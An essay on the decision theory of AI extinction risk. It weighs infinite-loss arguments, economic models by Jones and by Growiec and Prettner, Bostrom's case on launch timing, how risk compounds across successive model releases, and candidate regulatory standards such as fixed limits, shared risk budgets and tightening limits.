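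Under other assumptions, only the future with AI has infinite value, and the imagined government prefers to build AI at any extinction risk below 100%. The same arithmetic that makes an infinite harm outweigh any finite benefit now favors building AI, so the argument from infinite harm depends on the premise that benefits are finite. That premise is hard to defend for anyone who thinks extinction is infinitely bad because it destroys an endless future. On that view, saving such a future is an infinite gain, so an action that raised humanity's chance of lasting forever from 50% to 51% would have an infinite expected benefit.

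Pascal, who also posed the early problem of the ruined gambler, used an infinite payoff to argue for religious belief. In his *Pensées*, published in 1670, he reasoned that a believer gives up some finite pleasures for a chance of infinite happiness, so belief is the better bet even if God probably does not exist. Denis Diderot replied that an imam could reason the same way, which became known as the many-gods objection. For every god who might reward belief with infinite happiness, another might punish it, and the wager gives no way to choose between them.

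The argument that extinction is infinitely bad has a similar weakness. For almost any technology that might destroy humanity, someone can describe a disaster it might save humanity from. A modified crop might survive a blight that kills every other variety, or an AI system might stop an engineered plague. These scenarios may be far-fetched, but the argument applies to any probability above zero.

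A defender could answer that some disasters are much more likely than others, and that scientists have evidence about asteroids and plagues of a kind that nobody has about rival gods. The sensible choice is then the option with the lowest probability of extinction. But that choice depends only on comparing probabilities, so the infinite loss no longer affects it.

### Three repairs

One repair is to treat extinction as a very large but finite loss. A risk is then worth taking if its probability is less than the benefit divided by the loss. Suppose a technology would save a million lives. If extinction counts as the loss of the 8 billion people now alive, the highest acceptable risk is 1 in 8,000. If it also counts as the loss of 10 trillion future lives, the limit is about 1 in 10 million. Probabilities then matter again, and so does the number of exposures. But this also brings back the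 cost-benefit analysis that Taleb and colleagues wanted to exclude, and the acceptable risk depends heavily on how much future people count.

Another repair gives survival strict priority over other goods. People would compare options by the chance of survival alone, and consider wealth, health or freedom only to break a tie. This rule needs no infinite numbers and still distinguishes a 50% risk from one of 10^-30. But exact ties almost never happen, so a government following the rule would have to close every hospital if the money saved could lower the risk of extinction by one in a trillion.

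Both repairs leave open whether people should count only the risk that an action adds or humanity's total extinction risk from all sources. The choice can change whether an action is allowed. Suppose humanity faces a 1% risk of extinction this century, and a new technology would add 0.1 percentage points but remove 0.3 by preventing other disasters. A rule against adding any risk of ruin would forbid the technology. But the technology would lower the total risk to about 0.8%, so anyone who wants humanity to survive should accept it.

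Minimising total risk seems the best repair for someone whose main concern is survival, since being killed by an omission is no better for the victims than being killed by an action. But this does not justify every risky technology that has some protective use. If vaccines alone could remove the same 0.3% risk, people should use vaccines and avoid the 0.1% risk.

Removing a danger can also justify the risk from only one AI model, because the next model cannot remove the same danger again. If all dangers other than AI add up to a 1% risk of extinction, a series of AI models can offset no more than about 1% in total, however many there are. The case for accepting extinction risk from AI in order to reduce other extinction risks therefore depends on how large those other risks are.

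### How much extinction risk AI could remove

The risk of human extinction from natural causes is small. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates this risk from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000, a species would have only about a one in a million chance of lasting that long, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. If it were 1 in 87,000, the chance of lasting that long would be 10%, so the true rate is also probably below that. Applying the same method to the whole genus *Homo*, which is about 2 million years old, suggests that the yearly risk is probably below 1 in 870,000.

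The method covers every natural danger, including those nobody has thought of. Only a species that has survived can examine its own record, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested for survivorship bias using several models of how long a species takes to develop science. If extinction rates were high, most species that developed science would have done so unusually quickly and would have short histories. Humanity's long history is therefore still evidence of a low rate. When science depends on a single chance development, the bias changes the limits on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two. The bias becomes severe only if science always takes close to 200,000 years to develop, which the researchers find implausible.

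If natural dangers have a 1 in 87,000 chance of causing human extinction each year, the risk is about 0.1% per century. At 1 in 870,000, it is about 0.01%. An AI system that protected humanity from all natural dangers for a century could therefore offset at most about a 0.1% extinction risk from the system itself. Permanent protection would be worth much more, because natural risks add up over hundreds of thousands of years. But humanity does not need that protection immediately. Even an 800-year wait would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI by one percentage point.

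Humanity's long record can't be used to estimate the risk from dangers our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear and biological weapons, and these account for most of the risk that AI might remove. AI accounts for about 10 percentage points of Ord's 1 in 6 estimate for the next century, which leaves about 7 points for everything else. According to Growiec and Prettner, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with about 3 points coming from AI. Even if AI eliminated every other danger, it would remove only about 2 points of risk.

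Few of these other dangers seem likely to kill everyone. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, notes that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually all humans across the wide range of places they live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. A nuclear war could kill billions of people and still spare some islands in the southern hemisphere. To cause extinction, a pandemic would have to reach every isolated community. Preventing such disasters would be an immense benefit, but under a rule that counts only extinction, it would offset very little risk from AI.

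Growiec and Prettner compare extinction risks by their effect on humanity's expected lifespan. If natural dangers were the only threat, humanity could expect to survive at least a few hundred thousand years. Weapons might shorten this by a factor of 10 or 100. They think that transformative AI built without a guarantee of safety would probably reduce it to decades. This last figure is a judgement about a technology that does not yet exist, so it is much less certain than the estimate for natural dangers. They also note that AI could make other dangers worse, for example by designing deadly pathogens.

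The largest danger that an AI model could remove may come from another AI model. A careful developer could argue that releasing its system will keep a more reckless rival from dominating the market. If so, the aim of minimising total risk could justify the release. But every developer can make the same argument about its rivals, and a release that makes rivals hurry may increase the danger.

Safety work makes AI less dangerous over time, so the best moment to launch it depends on the danger of waiting. According to *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021), people should wait as long as another year of safety work removes more risk than other dangers add that year. Suppose safety work cuts the risk from AI by a tenth each year, and safe AI would end all other extinction risks. If those other risks total 0.1% a year, humanity's chance of survival is highest if it launches AI when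 the risk from AI has fallen to about 0.9%. If the only other risk is natural extinction, at 1 in 87,000 a year, people should wait until the risk from AI is about 0.01%. Binder found that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational, but by this reasoning that requires greater outside dangers or slower progress on safety than in these examples.

### How economists weigh growth against extinction

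AI might bring benefits besides survival, and economists who treat extinction as a finite loss have calculated how much risk would be worth taking for greater wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI system that raises economic growth to 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but carries a 1% risk of extinction for every year it runs.

Jones values life by what Americans will pay to avoid small risks of death. This puts a year of life at about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. A 1% yearly chance of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption. The AI system adds 10% to consumption, so society should keep it running. If the risk were 2% a year, it would be as bad as losing 12% of consumption, and society should switch the system off at once.

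As people grow richer, they value a year of life more relative to extra consumption. At a 1% risk, they should stop taking the risk when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption. How soon they reach that point depends on their risk aversion, the same γ that determines whether risk falls in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. People with a high γ gain little from becoming richer, so they will not risk much for more wealth.

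With a γ of 1, society should run the system for 40 years, by which time people would be 55 times richer and the cumulative risk of extinction would be one in three. With a γ of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people would be 57% richer and the cumulative risk would be 4%.

The difference is so large because well-being has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With a γ of 2 and Jones's other figures, a person today has 6 units of well-being a year and could never have more than 7, even with infinite wealth. An immediate, permanent rise from 6 to 7 would justify an extinction risk of at most 1 in 7. But when later years are given less weight, as Jones does, ordinary growth of 2% a year would provide half of that gain anyway. The highest justifiable risk is therefore 1 in 14, or about 7%.

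Jones also calculates the highest one-time risk that society should accept for different benefits.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If γ is 1 or less, society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and prefers a higher γ. With a higher γ, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years by halving the death rate matters much more than any amount of wealth, because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra consumption does.

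Giving more weight to the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable extinction risk. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as that weight increases, because more is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, partly because Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever.

Growiec and Prettner arrive at much lower limits. They suppose that AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year and that people discount the future at 3% a year. The highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is then 45% with a γ of 1, but only 0.28% with a γ of 1.5, a value they consider realistic. With a γ of 2, it is about 0.001%.

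These limits are so low largely because the model assumes that people are already close to the greatest well-being they could ever reach. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption relative to the level at which life is no better than death, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. With a γ of 1.5, people would already have 99.5% of the maximum well-being, and a year of life would be worth about 430 times yearly consumption, compared with Jones's figure of six. Replacing 430 with six, while keeping growth, discounting and γ the same, raises the limit from 0.28% to about 16%, so the lower limit is weak support for refusing almost all risk.

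The case for spending more on safety is stronger, since it does not depend on a high γ. Even with a γ of 1, society would accept a 45% risk of extinction to get transformative AI, but it would also give up 87.5% of its consumption every year to remove a 10% risk.

Neither model captures why the people who most fear extinction see it as a distinct kind of loss. With a γ of 1.5, Growiec and Prettner's imagined government would accept certain extinction as long as it came at least 196 years after AI took control, because discounting at 3% a year leaves everything after that with about 0.28% of the total weight. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that counting it as worse would lower the acceptable risk. Growiec and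 Prettner offer a reason to agree with them, which is that a population can replace its dead through new births only if someone survives.

### Whether people alive today should take the risk

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that if we care about people who already exist, we should weigh the risk of extinction from AI against the deaths they face without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within a few decades unless medicine changes radically. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease rather than to Russian roulette, in which a player who refuses to play is safe.

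His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could stop ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97%. Even if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

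These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom allows people to wait while safety improves, the acceptable risk is much lower. If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, people should launch at once if the risk is 5%. If it starts at 20% or 50%, they should wait until it falls to about 19%, which takes about eight months from 20% and more than nine years from 50%.

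Binder describes the same balance between safety work and the danger of waiting, but here the danger includes ordinary deaths. The table compares the results when safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year.

| Danger of waiting | Yearly risk | AI risk at which to launch |
|---|---|---|
| Natural extinction | 1 in 87,000 | 0.01% |
| Extinction from all causes except AI | 0.1% (assumed) | 0.9% |
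| Death of people now alive | 2.5% | 19% |

Someone who counts ordinary deaths would launch at about twenty times the risk acceptable to someone who counts only extinction, even if they agree about everything else. Bostrom himself took the other side in a 2003 paper. He counted everyone who might ever live, and so showed that very long delays could be best if they lowered existential risk.

Bostrom's more detailed models favour developing superintelligence quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before using it widely, since researchers learn most about safety once they can test the real system. A longer wait would be easier to justify if some other medical advance slowed ageing first. He warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret military projects, and he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

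In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds that disclaimer inadequate. He objects that the analysis leaves out future generations and nearly everything living people want besides their own long and pleasant lives. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000. He also criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent, and thinks nobody should build superintelligence until a solid majority of the world's population has agreed to it. The omission is conspicuous given the surgery comparison, because a surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient does wrong even if the odds are good.

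Life expectancy is also a poor measure of what people would accept. If 90% of humanity died tomorrow and the rest lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 140, but hardly anyone would call this an improvement. Bostrom's calculation gives the same result for that outcome as for a 90% chance that everyone dies and a 10% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. He notes that his probability of doom could equally stand for the share of people killed.

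One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that earlier generations were dying too. The commenter argued that if they had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on faint hopes of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct by now. This is a ruin argument because the risk compounds across generations. If each of fifty generations had accepted a 10% risk of extinction for a cure that never came, humanity would have had only a 0.5% chance of surviving. Bostrom could answer that earlier generations had no serious prospect of a cure, but then his case would depend on how likely superintelligence is to provide one.

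He replied to the critics that the interests of existing people are only one part of his more complex view. Some evidence suggests that the public gives those interests a good deal of weight. Another commenter cited a study by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked in the most straightforward way did not find human extinction uniquely bad. That makes it harder to predict the result of the kind of vote Häggström wants.

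The surgery comparison also assumes a single operation that cures the patient. AI companies release one model after another, and most of them will not cure ageing. Suppose forty releases each carry a 1% risk of extinction and only the last brings the cure. The cure then has to justify the cumulative risk of 33%, not just the 1% risk of the final release. By Bostrom's arithmetic, a cure that added 20 years to people's lives would barely justify that risk.

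## Whether accepting one small risk means accepting every later one

A developer could object to adding up the risks of forty releases because each release is a separate decision and nobody chooses all forty at once. Defenders of the ruin argument reply with its last premise, that a reason that justifies one exposure also justifies the next.

### The case for drawing the line now

*On extinction risk over time and AI* makes the most forceful case for the premise. It argues that people who think a risk of extinction is sometimes worth taking might have approved the first atomic bomb test or the first particle accelerator, and that they will hear other persuasive cases for taking such a risk in future.

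1. If a reason is good enough to justify a risk of extinction now, an equally good reason will justify one later.
2. Such reasons will keep turning up, so anyone who accepts them will go on taking risks until humanity is extinct.
3. Planning to stop later does not help, because people who put off stopping today will have the same grounds for putting it off when the time comes.
4. It is unreasonable to accept near-certain extinction.

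Therefore, people have to stop now.

Step 1 is true only if the later case resembles the earlier one in everything that matters, and the amount at stake often changes. Suppose a gambler with $5 million can play a game that pays $100,000 a round but carries a 1% chance each round of losing everything. Another round raises the gambler's average fortune only while that fortune is below $9.9 million. A gambler who cares only about the average will stop after 49 wins, without having planned to or changed standards. Similarly, in one of Jones's examples, society runs a risky AI system for 40 years and then switches it off because people have become rich enough to have more to lose.

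However, the stopping point comes late. The gambler has a 39% chance of losing everything within those 49 rounds, and the cumulative risk in Jones's example is one in three. Judging each risk on its merits can commit someone to accepting many later risks, though not all of them.

Step 3 is about self-control more than logic. People who must stop at some point need not stop now, since they could choose a definite later point. The essay predicts that any such point will be postponed. That is a reasonable fear, given how much money companies can make from the next AI model, but people who cannot keep to a limit set for next year may not keep to a limit of zero either. One practical advantage of zero is that the next developer has no earlier exception to cite as a precedent.

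The size of the risk matters to the four steps only through the claim that it will add up to near-certainty, which is false for some activities. A driver who finds today's trip worth the danger will presumably think the same tomorrow, but a lifetime of driving carries only about a 1% chance of death.

The essay allows two exceptions. People may accept an extinction risk from AI if AI reduces other extinction risks by at least as much, or to avoid a fate worse than extinction. The essay's example of such a fate is permanent rule by a government like the one in George Orwell's *1984*. Some people in American AI companies fear this will happen if China wins the race to build advanced AI.

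The exception for offsetting risks has a limit, because AI can remove a given danger only once. But a company that releases a model because it fears China can give the same reason for every later model, so the essay's own objection to postponing the line also applies to the exception for avoiding a worse fate.

One commenter on *On extinction risk over time and AI* objected that successfully building advanced AI would not be "just another draw out of the extinction urn", because it could make the world safe enough to end the draws. Suppose each new model has a 1% chance of causing extinction and, if it does not, a 10% chance of making the world permanently safe. The chance that the series ends in ruin is then

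1% / (1% + 99% × 10%) = 9.2%,

whereas without any chance of permanent safety, ruin would be certain in the long run. This is a good reply on behalf of a model that might really bring lasting safety. It does little for a slightly better chatbot.

The same commenter did not conclude that companies should keep developing advanced AI. They thought the risk of extinction from anything else was vanishingly small for the foreseeable future, so humanity had time to pause AI for decades while researchers worked on controlling it. An individual company is in a different position, because its rivals may build the technology even if it stops.

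### A limit for each model

Häggström is as worried about AI as the LessWrong essayist, but he rejects a limit of zero on acceptable risk. Whenever he crosses a street, he writes, there is some chance that he will set off a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn and a chance meeting in Sarajevo in 1914 led to the First World War. He puts that chance above 10^-30. If GPT-5 had a 10^-30 chance of ending civilization, that risk would hardly be worth worrying about.

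A risk can be so small that the total stays small even after many repetitions. If 8 billion people each crossed ten streets a day for a billion years, and every crossing carried a 10^-30 risk of extinction, the cumulative risk would be about 3 in 100 million. A rule against ever accepting a risk of extinction would still forbid every crossing.

The limit must therefore lie above 10^-30, and Häggström considers one in a million. At that risk, a model would kill an average of 8,000 of the 8 billion people now alive, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". Counting the 10^16 people who might live on Earth in future raises the average to 10 billion. He treats neither figure as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. He names no limit, saying only that it is far above 10^-30 and far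 below the current risk, which he judged in August 2025 to be in double-digit percentages. He also says developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model.

In February 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" in *Should GPT exist?* as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in return for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

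Häggström warns against treating a small extinction risk as acceptable for each new model, because the risks would compound. At 2% per release, the cumulative chance of extinction would pass 50% with the 35th release.

Aaronson's definition does not support applying the 2% to each model separately. His Faust parameter of 2% is the risk he would accept in exchange for all the answers together, including the true quantum theory of gravity, and no single model supplies them all. If it took 35 models, a total risk of 2% would allow each one about 0.058%, or 1 in 1,700. A commenter on Aaronson's post thought nobody could reasonably put the risk of doom from AI below about 30%. If so, even a total of 2% is already a reason to stop.

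### Two acceptable acts, one unacceptable pair

Any limit that applies to acts one at a time has the same weakness. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, used this weakness to argue against moral theories that forbid some kinds of act whatever the consequences. Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, describes their central example. Two skiers are coming down a mountain by different paths, and each will trigger an avalanche that kills ten people unless a marksman shoots that skier first. The marksman's moral theory requires killing a murderer to save the victims but forbids killing anyone who endangers them by accident. The marksman cannot tell from a distance whether either skier is a murderer.

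Suppose the theory lets the marksman shoot a skier when the chance that the skier is innocent is below 10%, and that each of two skiers has an independent 9% chance of being innocent. The marksman may shoot either one, considered separately. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.91², or 17.2%, so the marksman may not shoot both. Similarly, two AI releases with a 1.9% risk each would separately fall below a 2% limit, but their combined risk of 3.8% would exceed it.

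Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the objection to every theory that gives one consideration strict priority, so that no amount of a lesser good can outweigh it. The claim that no benefit can justify a risk of extinction has this form, and *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* represents the precautionary principle in a similar way.

Huemer sees three options for such a theory when people are unsure whether an act is of the forbidden kind. It can forbid every act that has any chance of being of that kind, which rules out nearly everything. It can forbid an act only when it is certain to be of that kind, which rules out almost nothing. Or it can set a threshold in between, which conflicts with a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong": if it is right to do A whether or not one does B, and right to do B whether or not one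 does A, then it is right to do both.

The words "whether or not" matter because one act can make another wrong. A bomb disposal officer might be able to defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but cutting both would set it off. This is not a counterexample, because cutting the red wire is wrong if the officer also cuts the blue one. The two skiers are different because shooting one does not affect whether the other is innocent.

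### Replies to the puzzle

Patrick Hawley defends thresholds by applying them to whole sequences of acts. On this view, the marksman may shoot either skier but not both. Huemer replies that a limit on sequences would make criminal justice impossible. If courts could run at most a 1% risk of ever punishing an innocent person, and each person they convicted had a 1 in 100,000 chance of being innocent, they would exceed the limit after about a thousand convictions.

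This objection is weaker against a limit on extinction risk. A court that punishes one innocent person can still avoid punishing a second, so the chance of at least one mistake is a poor measure of how well courts do. Extinction can happen only once, and the chance that it ever happens is what people want to keep low.

Huemer's other objection applies fully to AI. If the limit covers everybody's acts, one person may have to refrain because a stranger took a risk yesterday. If it covers only a person's own acts, the standard of proof in a trial depends on who sits on the jury. A juror who has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need to be 99% sure of guilt next time, while a new juror needs only 95%. For AI companies, a shared limit could mean that one company's release bars a more careful rival from releasing anything, while under separate limits the total risk would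 grow with the number of companies.

*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) bases the threshold on what each individual is entitled to object to. Neither skier faces more than a 9% chance of wrongful death, so neither has an objection, and the marksman may shoot both. Huemer answers with a soldier who can end a just war in one of two ways. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or he can let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, along with the million innocent people inside. At a threshold of 10% per person, the soldier has to destroy the city.

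Their reply does little to justify taking repeated risks of extinction, because each one threatens the same people. However, it allows the risk to be counted afresh for each generation. If nobody may face more than a 1% risk of extinction in an 80-year life, humanity could accept an extinction risk of about 0.013% a year forever without wronging any individual, and it would have a 72% chance of being extinct within 10,000 years.

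Tarsney proposes judging each choice by itself, with no further test for the pair. He points out that moral theories of this kind already work this way, since they forbid telling one lie now even to avoid telling five later. The proposal runs into a problem when a single bullet could kill both skiers. If the marksman could also shoot them separately, Tarsney counts the single shot as two choices and allows it. If the marksman must shoot both or neither, the shot is one choice with a 17.2% risk, and the theory forbids it. Tarsney admits that this is extremely counterintuitive.

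The harm is much greater when the risk is extinction. Judging each choice by itself would let a company release 35 models, each with an extinction risk of just under 2%, while forbidding a single model with a risk of 50%, though the total chance of extinction is about the same.

Huemer's own solution is to give up strict priority. If extinction counts as an enormous but finite loss, a 1.9% risk counts as about 1.9% of that loss and a 3.8% risk as about twice as much. There is then no threshold that two small risks could cross together. This removes the paradox, but it also means that a large enough benefit can justify a risk of extinction.

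### The self-torturer

Philosophers have studied the same pattern in choices that involve no risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* gives self-destructive addiction and environmental destruction as examples of harm from a series of choices that each seemed sensible. The best-known case is in Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). A person wears a device that sends an electric current through the body, at a strength set by a dial from 0 to 1,000. Neighbouring settings feel the same. Each week the wearer may turn the dial up by one setting in return for $10,000, but may never turn it down.

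Each turn seems to bring the wearer money with no added pain. Yet after enough turns, the wearer is in so much pain that they would gladly return all the money to be back at zero. Quinn argues that the wearer should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and stick to it, even though one more turn will still look attractive then.

Quinn's answer only partly supports the demand to stop now. It confirms that a series of individually reasonable choices can end terribly. But someone who stops at setting 15 has $150,000 and hardly any pain, and is better off than someone who never touched the dial. The answer therefore gives a reason to plan a stopping point, but no reason to refuse the first step.

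Repeated extinction risk differs from the dial in two ways. The wearer's pain builds up and eventually serves as a warning, whereas life in a world that has survived a hundred exposures may feel exactly as it did before the first. The wearer also cannot detect the harm from one turn, while people can weigh a 1% chance of extinction against the benefit of one more exposure. An extinction risk resembles one turn of the dial mainly when people treat it as too small to count.

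### Risks small enough to ignore

Anyone who applies a de minimis threshold to each risk separately accepts every later risk that also falls below it. In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argue against both a version that ignores risks below a certain probability and one that also takes the size of the harm into account.

Their main objection is that the verdict depends on how people divide up a risk. Suppose a chemical gives everyone exposed to it a one in a million chance of dying, and regulators ignore a risk if the chance that it kills anyone is below 1%. In a town of 1,000 people, the chance that anyone dies is 0.1%, so the town's regulator ignores it. If 10,000 such towns each follow this rule, about ten people will die, and the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 22,000. A regulator applying the same rule to all the towns together would not ignore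 the risk.

A developer can divide an extinction risk over time in the same way. Under a threshold of one in a million, a model with a 2% risk fails, but about 20,200 small updates with a one-in-a-million risk each would all pass, even though their total risk is also 2%. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) makes the general point that people who ignore improbable outcomes will act differently depending on how someone describes the possibilities.

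Lundgren and Stefánsson object to the obvious remedy, applying the threshold to the total risk, because a regulator would then have to predict every other risk people will take, including those from chemicals nobody has yet invented. The threshold was meant to spare regulators from examining small risks, but applying it to the total creates more work than it saves.

Basing the threshold on natural risk does not solve the problem either. One proposal treats a man-made risk as negligible if it is no greater than the natural risk of the same kind. The natural risk of extinction is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year. But a hundred technologies that each carried a risk of 1 in 87,000 would together add more than 0.1% a year, which would make extinction more likely than not within about 600 years.

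Ignoring small risks completely also leads to odd choices between otherwise identical options. *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* discusses two playground paints that are identical except that one slightly raises the risk of cancer. If the increase is below the threshold, the rule treats the paints as equally good, even though nobody has any reason to choose the more dangerous one.

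Stefánsson and Lundgren report in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022) that Aven and Seif consider the principle of ignoring risks below a threshold useful in practice. That is plausible when exposures are few and nobody has an incentive to split them into smaller ones. Neither condition holds for AI companies, which update their models constantly.

Price suggests one in ten million as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. He takes it from commercial aviation, which has roughly 100,000 flights a day and about three serious accidents a year, or about one accident per ten million flights. Airlines still have those three accidents a year because they fly so often, so the limit means little for AI until someone specifies which unit of AI use or development it applies to. If each model release carried that risk, a dozen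 releases a year would take more than half a million years to make extinction more likely than not. If each person's use of AI for a week carried it, 700 million users would make extinction practically certain in the first week.

### Ways to end the series

People who accept some risk of extinction need a rule that caps the total risk. The table compares a 2% limit on each release with three rules that keep the total to 2%.

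| Rule | Highest risk allowed | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Same limit for every release | 2% each time | 50.7% after 35 releases, certain in the limit |
| Risk budget shared equally by 35 releases | 0.058% each time | 2% |
| Planned stop after one release | 2% once | 2% |
| Limit that halves with each release | 1%, then 0.5%, 0.25% and so on | Just under 2%, however many releases follow |

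All three depend on judging a whole policy instead of a single act. Anyone can reject the policy of accepting every 2% risk, because it will probably end in extinction within 35 releases, without first deciding whether one release is worth a 2% risk. The drawback is that people must sometimes refuse a risk that would have been worth taking if it were the only one. They also have to decide how broad the policy is, and a narrower description makes it easier to divide the risk again into pieces that look harmless. A company may describe its policy as covering one family of models, while a government might include all AI, or every dangerous technology.

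White (2017), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, considers whether the rational verdict on a pattern of choices might differ from the verdict on each choice in it, and concludes that this does not adequately solve Quinn's puzzle. A person at the dial still has to decide whether to turn it today, and needs to know which verdict to follow.

A risk budget settles that by making each decision depend on how much of the total remains. But it forces survivors to count past risks that can no longer hurt them. Suppose two worlds have the same technology and prospects, but one has used up its budget over 35 releases and the other has just begun. The next release offers both the same benefit at the same risk, yet only the second world may go ahead. Letting the first world start a new budget would seem fairer, but if budgets can always be renewed, they don't limit the total risk. Fifty successive budgets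 of 2% give a 64% chance of extinction.

Planning a stopping point takes less record-keeping but more resolve. When the last permitted release has gone well, the next one will look at least as attractive, and the people in charge may not be those who made the plan. They will sometimes have good reasons to change it, such as a discovery that makes the next model much safer. Forbidding changes would prevent them from using such discoveries, but allowing changes for any good reason could let them postpone stopping forever, as the LessWrong essay predicts. The stopping point is also somewhat arbitrary. At a 1% risk each, three exposures carry a total risk of 3.0% and four carry 3.9%, with no special threshold between them.

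A test that becomes stricter with each release can limit the total risk without a final release or a forecast of how many releases there will be. But it soon becomes almost impossible to pass. If the limit starts at 1% and halves each time, the 21st release must have a risk below 1 in 100 million, and nobody knows how to demonstrate that for an advanced AI system. A gentler rule, under which the limit falls by a tenth each time, allows 0.12% for the 21st release but raises the total risk to almost 10%. Under either rule, later companies face a harder test than earlier ones, which gives every company a reason to release its riskiest models first.

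## What safety standard the argument supports for AI releases

Governments could hold frontier AI developers to one of four standards. They could require zero risk from every release, set a small fixed risk limit for each release, cap the total risk from all developers' releases, or lower the per-release limit as releases go on. The table compares these standards, using a limit of 1 in 10,000 or a total of 1% where a standard needs a number.

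| Standard | Highest risk for the 1st release | Highest risk for the 100th | Cumulative risk after 100 releases | Cumulative risk after 1,000 releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero risk | None | None | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed limit | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| Budget of 1% for 100 releases | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | Still 1.0%, because releases stop at 100 |
| Tightening limit (0.61% divided by the square of the release's number) | 1 in 164 | 1 in 1.6 million | 1.0% | 1.0% |

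### The case for and against each standard

A limit of zero extinction risk per release would keep risk from accumulating, however many releases there were. It would also prevent developers from dividing a risk into pieces small enough to pass. The main objection is that nobody could ever show that a model meets the limit, however safe it was. Even with a zero limit on new releases, the models people already use would still pose some risk.

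A fixed limit on the risk from each release is the easiest standard to administer. A regulator can apply it to one model at a time without knowing how many will follow, and a new company faces the same test as an old one. The objection is Häggström's warning that small risks compound, which matters less the lower the limit is. At a dozen releases a year, a limit of 1 in 10,000 allows a cumulative risk of 11% over a century, while a limit of 1 in a million allows 0.12%. A low enough limit would be safe for any period people plan for, but it is harder to verify that a model meets a lower limit.

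The ruin argument is about the chance that extinction ever happens, and a risk budget limits that chance. Suppose governments allow a total risk of 1% over the next 100 releases. Each release may then carry a risk of 1 − 0.99^(1/100), or about 1 in 9,950. If all companies together release a dozen models a year, the budget lasts about eight years. If four companies each plan 100 releases, the same 1% has to cover 400 releases, and the limit for each falls to about 1 in 40,000. If each company instead had its own 1% budget, the total risk would be 3.9%.

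The shares need not be equal. If 99 of the 100 models each carried a risk of 1 in 100,000, about 0.9% would remain for the last. Developers could save most of the budget for a model that might make the world permanently safer.

The main objection to a shared risk budget is that nobody can currently run one. Somebody would have to divide it among competing companies, rival governments and firms that do not yet exist, and it would fail if one large country ignored it. The total is also hard to defend, because even a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths among people now alive.

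A tightening limit caps the total risk as long as the successive limits have a finite sum, and they can fall fairly gently. If the limit starts at 0.1% and falls by a tenth each time, the total also stays below 1%, but the 100th release must have a risk below 1 in 34 million. Setting each limit at 0.61% divided by the square of the release's number gives about the same total and allows the 100th release a risk about 20 times higher. The drawback is that the limit is loosest at the start and strictest later, when models are more capable and probably more dangerous. A supporter could answer that developers who can't make safety improve faster than capability ought to stop.

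Compounding supports the budget and the tightening limit, because both cap the total risk. It supports a fixed limit on each release only if that limit is very low for the number of releases people expect. It gives no reason to prefer zero risk to a total risk of, say, one in a billion.

### Why testing cannot show that the risk is zero

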